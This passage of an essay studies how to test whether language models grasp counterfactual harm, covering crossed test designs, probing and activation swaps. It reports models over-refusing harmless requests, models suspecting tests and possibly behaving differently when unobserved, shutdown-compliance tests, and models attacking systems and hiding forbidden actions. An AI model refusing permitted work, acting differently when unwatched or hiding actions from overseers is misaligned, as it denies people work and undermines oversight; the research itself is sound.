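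Small differences in the text can still give the answer away. To limit this, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. In 89 pairs the difference is moral, for example in honesty or consent, in 96 it concerns some other norm, and in 40 it is merely descriptive. The last two sets help to show whether a model responds to morality in particular or to any broken rule. The researchers wrote all the pairs before running any pretrained model on them. They then drew the 96 norm pairs at random 5,000 times and kept the draw that best matched the moral pairs in length and in the size and position of the change. A test of harm could likewise add pairs in which an equally prominent but irrelevant number changes, such as the patient's ward.

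### Crossed designs that researchers have run

The four designs in the table are proposals, but researchers have run related tests for harm. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, built 150 groups of four requests. In each request, a background sentence controls how risky the request sounds, and a question controls how dangerous an answer would be. They recorded whether 12 open models answered or refused, so the test measured the models' behaviour, not just their statements about harm. The table shows six of the models.

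| Model | Answered a dangerous request in mild wording | Refused a harmless request in alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% |

The two columns are informative only together, since a model could score zero in the first by refusing everything and zero in the second by answering everything. None of the 12 models did well on both. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on how a request sounds and too little on the consequences of answering it. Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem, since the version of Qwen3 that does this resisted dangerous requests about as well as the ordinary version but refused many more harmless ones. All 12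 models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

This test varies the consequences of an answer, but not whether the harm would have happened anyway. It has no cases where, for example, a dangerous fact is in every library, so withholding it may make nobody safer. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) comes closer by varying whether the harm was avoidable in moral dilemmas generated from causal templates. *MoCa* (2023) defines this distinction by whether the harm would have occurred if the agent hadn't acted. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both judged an action less permissible when the harm was avoidable, and avoidability affected GPT-4's ratings more than whether the harm was a means to an end or a side effect. But the study used only ten scenarios, and the models judged other people's actions instead of choosing their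 own.

Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files. These requests supply part of a crossed set for corrigibility, because they were worded as shutdown requests but did not reflect a decision by the overseer. A full set would use every wording both for requests that came from the overseer and for requests that did not.

### Facts the system has to infer

In most of these designs, the system only has to read the decisive fact. A test of counterfactual reasoning should also include cases where it has to infer that fact, as Vashishtha and colleagues did with computer programs. The two treatments provide a simple pair of such cases. The tester describes how each drug works, gives the probabilities of the three background factors and reports that a patient died after treatment 1. Changing only the "1" to a "2" raises the chance that the patient would have lived without treatment from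 zero to 50%, and no sentence states the answer. She should swap the names of the drugs in half the cases so that the digit itself doesn't become a cue.

The setting should be unfamiliar too. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and found that models could probably solve many of them by recalling facts. They favour tests that use invented stories, where recall doesn't help. An invented disease would serve the same purpose here. Inventing the facts is also safer than telling a model to imagine a self-contained world, because, as they warn, the model may still use what it knows about the real one.

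Even a carefully crossed set may contain cues that the tester hasn't thought of. She can look for them by training a simple classifier on superficial features of the questions, as Clarke and colleagues did with CLadder. If the classifier does much better than chance, the answers can still be predicted from the wording. She also has to keep the question templates out of the models' training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% on newly generated CLadder questions, and after 16,000 examples all four scored above 94%.

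### Coherence and choices

The answers to related questions must be consistent with one another, so a tester can find mistakes without knowing the truth. The reversal check that Lin and colleagues ran on small models is one example. Estimates of harm could be checked too. If a system's answers are that treatment 2 saves 40 patients in every hundred and kills ten who would have lived, it should also answer that the treatment adds 30 survivors. An answer that the treatment kills 25 patients who would have lived must be wrong, because only 20 of every hundred treated patients die. A tester could apply these checks to real hospital records, but they would not detect every error. A system would pass both checks if it answered that treatment 2 saved 30 patients and killed nobody who would have lived, although it would be wrong about the harm.

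Since models' choices don't always match their stated answers, a test should also measure choices. It could find how many extra lives a harmful treatment must save before a system chooses it. Suppose treatment 1 saves 80 patients in every hundred, and an improved treatment 2 still kills ten who would have lived untreated but saves a few more of the others. Under the harm penalty λ that Richens and colleagues propose, a system should switch to treatment 2 once it saves more than 10λ extra patients. If the system switches at five, λ is 0.5. A system that ignores harm switches at one extra survivor, and a system with a fixed rule against treatment 2 never switches.

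The tester would then use the version of the disease that nobody survives untreated, where treatment 2 harms no one, and adjust treatment 1 so that the two drugs again save equally many patients. A system whose choices depend on harm should now switch to treatment 2 as soon as it saves one more patient than treatment 1. If the system still requires five extra survivors, it was responding to something about the drug other than harm.

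### Can a system pass with enough cues?

A sceptic might reply that these methods eliminate only one cue at a time. A system that had learned enough cues, such as blood counts, spare keys and ladybirds, could pass every test anyone thought to write, and its behaviour would look the same as a system's with the concept.

If the cues gave the right answer in every possible case, the sceptic would be right that the system relies on them, but this wouldn't count against counterfactual grounding, which depends on how answers and choices vary, not on the mechanism that produces them. Some cues also aren't superficial. A blood count that shows whether a patient could have survived is evidence that a good doctor would use too.

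The objection matters for cues that work in the tested cases and fail elsewhere. A large number of possible cases provides some protection. If the right answer depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million possible combinations. A system that had memorised 10,000 of them would recognise about 1% of the cases in a random sample. If it still got 90% right, it must be using some rule that carries over to new combinations. That rule might be a shortcut, because three of the facts might be enough to give the right answer 90% of the time. A simple classifier would probably find such a shortcut, and the tester could then write more cases where the shortcut fails.

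Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a system reliably changes its answer when only the wording changes, it lacks counterfactual grounding in that case, whatever its overall score. A high score is evidence only about cases like those in the test. The two models of the medical AI agree about every ordinary patient, so testing more ordinary patients would not tell them apart, but asking the AI to choose a treatment for people who take the second drug would. Bellot and colleagues prove that knowing how a system behaves under additional conditions never makes it less predictable and can make it more so. Once the random error is small, a tester therefore learns more by adding new conditions than more cases of the same kind.

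However, she can't include every condition. In particular, if a system can recognise tests, she can't test how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a finite set of tests can't single out such a system's underlying alignment. The tests can only narrow the possibilities to a class of systems that all comply during the test and may behave differently outside it.

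## Can looking inside a model settle the question?

If two systems both comply during a test but behave differently from each other outside it, their calculations must differ. Engineers can look for the difference because they can record every number a language model computes. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

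To show that a model represents a counterfactual, an experimenter must find a state inside the model that varies with the counterfactual, and show that changing that state changes the model's answers or choices. Finding such a state isn't enough alone, because a system with λ = 0 may calculate harm perfectly and ignore it. Showing that a state affects the answers isn't enough either, because a state that responds only to alarming words can also do that.

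### Reading a state

Researchers look for the first kind of evidence by probing. They record a model's activations while it processes many cases, label each case with the fact they are interested in, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If it predicts the labels of new cases well, the activations contain the information.

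The labels for a harm probe have to come from invented cases where the researcher has specified the causal model. Harmful and harmless cases must each appear in both alarming and neutral wording, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting alarming words. A probe for Ruth's informed wishes would likewise need cases in which the insect count would change her answer.

A probe can also compute something that the model has not computed. Suppose the activations contain two separate numbers. One is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if he would have lived untreated and 0 otherwise. The drug harmed him if both are 1, so a linear probe can detect harm perfectly by adding them and checking whether the total is above 1.5, even if the model never combined them.

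A harder test is to probe for whether the treatment made any difference to survival. It did if the patient died but would have lived without it, or lived but would have died without it. No weighted sum of the actual and counterfactual outcomes can separate these cases from the others with a single threshold, so a successful linear probe is better evidence that the model has combined the two outcomes itself, though it would not show that the model uses the result.

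### Swapping a state between two patients

An experimenter has to change a state to find out whether the model uses it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions for this purpose in 2020 and 2021. The experimenter runs the model on one case and records the activations at a chosen location. She then runs the model on a second case, replaces the activations at that location with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers finish the calculation.

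She compares the result with the prediction of a structural causal model that describes how she thinks the network solves the task. This comparison is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a foundation for research on mechanisms inside neural networks. Each variable in the causal model corresponds to a part of the network. The causal model is an accurate abstraction if, for every pair of cases, a swap in the network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the causal model.

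A network is a structural causal model whose functions engineers know, so they can rerun exactly the same case with one internal state changed, which they couldn't do with a patient.

Suppose three patients took treatment 2:

- Ana died, but would have lived untreated.
- Ben died, and would have died untreated.
- Cal lived, and would have lived untreated.

The drug harmed only Ana. If a model judges this by comparing outcomes, one of its components should encode the outcome under the baseline, which here is no treatment. Copying that component from Ben's case into Ana's should change her verdict from "harmed" to "not harmed", and the reverse swap should change Ben's to "harmed". A component that encodes the final verdict would produce the same two changes, but the swaps from Cal's case distinguish the two kinds of component.

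| Copied from | Copied into | Verdict if the component carries the baseline outcome | Verdict if it carries the finished verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | Not harmed | Not harmed |
| Ana | Ben | Harmed | Harmed |
| Cal | Ben | Harmed | Not harmed |
| Cal | Ana | Harmed | Not harmed |

The third row is especially informative because the drug harmed neither Ben nor Cal. The model should return "harmed" only if it combines Ben's death with the fact that Cal would have lived without treatment. A further check is to swap the component between an alarming and a calm description of Ana's case, which should not change the model's answer.

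The same method can test a model's choices. Suppose a model prescribes treatment 2 only when it saves at least five more patients in every hundred than treatment 1. The experimenter could replace the baseline component with one copied from a run about the version of the disease that nobody survives untreated. If the model required the five-patient margin because of harm, it should now prescribe treatment 2 even when it saves only one more patient in every hundred. If the swap changes the model's answers about harm but not its prescriptions, the model uses the component to answer those questions but not to decide what to prescribe.

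### When one unit does not hold one fact

A network may spread a fact over many units. Suppose the baseline and actual outcomes are each 1 for survival and 0 for death, and that one unit holds their sum while another holds the baseline outcome minus the actual one. The values of the two units are (1, 1) for Ana, (0, 0) for Ben and (2, 0) for Cal.

Copying Cal's first unit into Ben's case gives (2, 0), which changes both facts about Ben. Copying the second unit changes nothing. To change only the baseline outcome, the experimenter has to copy the total of Cal's two units while keeping the difference between Ben's. This sets Ben's units to (1, 1), the same as Ana's. *Causal Abstraction* calls such swaps distributed interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search uses training to find which combination of units to swap.

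Designers could also try to create the component instead of searching for it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training a network so that swaps inside it have the effects that a chosen causal model predicts. To do this for harm, designers would already need to know the right causal model, and they couldn't learn it from outcome data.

### A map that does the reasoning

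An alignment map translates between the variables of a causal model and a network's activations. In the example, the map was simple addition and subtraction, but the definition of causal abstraction allows a map of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. A successful match with such a map would therefore reveal nothing about the network.

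For example, a network might judge harm only by tone. Its activations would still differ slightly from case to case. A complicated enough map could use these differences to identify each patient, then label the activations using a stored record of whether he would have lived untreated. For a swap, it could insert activations from any case in which the network gives the verdict the causal model predicts. The network would appear to compare outcomes, although only the map does so.

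One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most studies already do. This works if networks store the relevant facts in linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable in non-linear form. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information in non-linear form, and the evidence from a model trained on the board game Othello is disputed. Researchers who search mostly with linear maps will mostly find linear representations, so the lack of known exceptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

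Another reply is to fit the map on some cases and test it on others. A map that had memorised Ana, Ben and Cal would fail on new patients. But a powerful map might learn a general rule for computing the baseline outcome from the blood count, and so succeed on new patients too. A researcher could check for this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it worked equally well there, its success on the trained model would be no evidence that training had taught the model anything about harm.

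### What Vernier found behind the change of names

An experimenter can copy all the activations for a token without a map, but then she can't be sure which of the facts in them made the difference. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) uses this approach to study why models answer causal questions differently when symbols replace the familiar names, the effect that Caliper measured. The model may lose information it needs when the names disappear, or it may still have the information but fail to use it in the same way.

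Yu gave several open models extra training on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in its original wording and with symbols replacing the names, then looked for internal changes. On 200 new questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with the original names and from 54.5% to 89.3% with symbols. The gain may come partly from learning CLadder's templates, since Clarke and colleagues found that a simple classifier could exploit them almost as well.

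Yu used a probe to test whether the extra training had closed the gap by erasing the story behind each question. Yu trained the probe to identify the family of names used in the original questions, then applied it to the versions with symbols. It was right 48.0% of the time before the extra training and 69.5% afterwards, so the extra training had made the story easier to recover. The correct answers don't depend on the names, which illustrates why a successful probe can't show that information matters to an answer.

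To look for evidence of use, Yu tested the models as they were before the extra training. In each run with symbols, Yu replaced the activations for the last token of the prompt with those from the run with the original names. The swap worked best about 80% of the way through the network. After the swap, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as it had to the original question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the activations came from an unrelated question. The matched swap also raised its accuracy with symbols from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% for the original questions. Qwen2.5-14B gave its original answer 99.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so at least 98% of the time.

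These results are good evidence that the copied activations control the answer. They are much weaker evidence of causal reasoning, because activations so late in the network may contain little more than a "yes" or "no". In the example of the three patients, they would then represent the final answer rather than a baseline outcome. Qwen2.5-7B also answered more than a third of the original questions incorrectly, and the swap transferred wrong answers along with right ones.

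Yu also tried to repair the models by applying one fixed adjustment to every question with symbols. No adjustment closed the gap on the causal questions, and a typical one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 54% to 48%. The difference between the two versions evidently depends on the question, so a single "causal reasoning" direction in the activations is unlikely to explain it.

Three of the nine models did not show the proposed mechanism:

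- In Phi-3-mini, the gap closed mostly because accuracy on the original questions fell, and the activations for the two versions came no closer together.
- Gemma-2-2B became more accurate on both versions, but its intermediate leanings towards "yes" or "no" disagreed more than before.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B still had a gap of 3.5 points, and the probe became less accurate.

Qwen2.5-3B showed the mechanism although it is smaller than Phi-3-mini, so size alone can't explain the failures. On CRASS, which was not part of the training, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B shrank only from 34 to 25 points. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects a real loss of information, since many CRASS questions can't be answered without their nouns. Yu states that the method does not prove any model has learned a causal algorithm.

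### Turning activations into text

Probes and swaps can test only for states that a researcher has thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It trains two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

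In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A text description of the model's activations at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time, typically producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". In those runs, changing the state that the researchers had interpreted as a plan changed what the model wrote.

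The method has also detected beliefs about people. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the text suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English prompts with responses still in other languages. In another experiment, they used edited text to change the model's beliefs about which responses would earn a reward. A belief about what earns a reward is closer to a belief about what the overseer wants, but the two are still different.

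The texts can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it hasn't said so. The researchers can't check this directly, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs. But they found such suspicions more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. For corrigibility, the next step would be to edit out the suspicion and repeat a shutdown request. If the model then stopped complying, its earlier compliance had depended on suspecting a test.

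However, the texts sometimes contain false statements. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the text may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. Wrong details are a serious problem for counterfactuals, because "this patient would have lived untreated" and "this patient would have died untreated" have the same theme.

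More targeted tools may do better with such details. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably finds the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning. Whether a patient would have lived untreated is a fact of this kind. The new lens uses a single linear map at each layer, so it also satisfies the usual restriction on maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

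OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe earlier work that looked more broadly for the sources of misaligned behaviour. It compared a model's internal features before and after harmful fine-tuning, starting with the features whose activity had changed most. A feature found this way might track harm or a hostile tone that usually accompanies harm. Swapping the feature between cases like Ana's and Ben's, with the tone held constant, would help distinguish the two.

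Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now put less emphasis on explaining entire networks. Google DeepMind's team announced a turn to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives Anthropic's reasons for a similar shift. One is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

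Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
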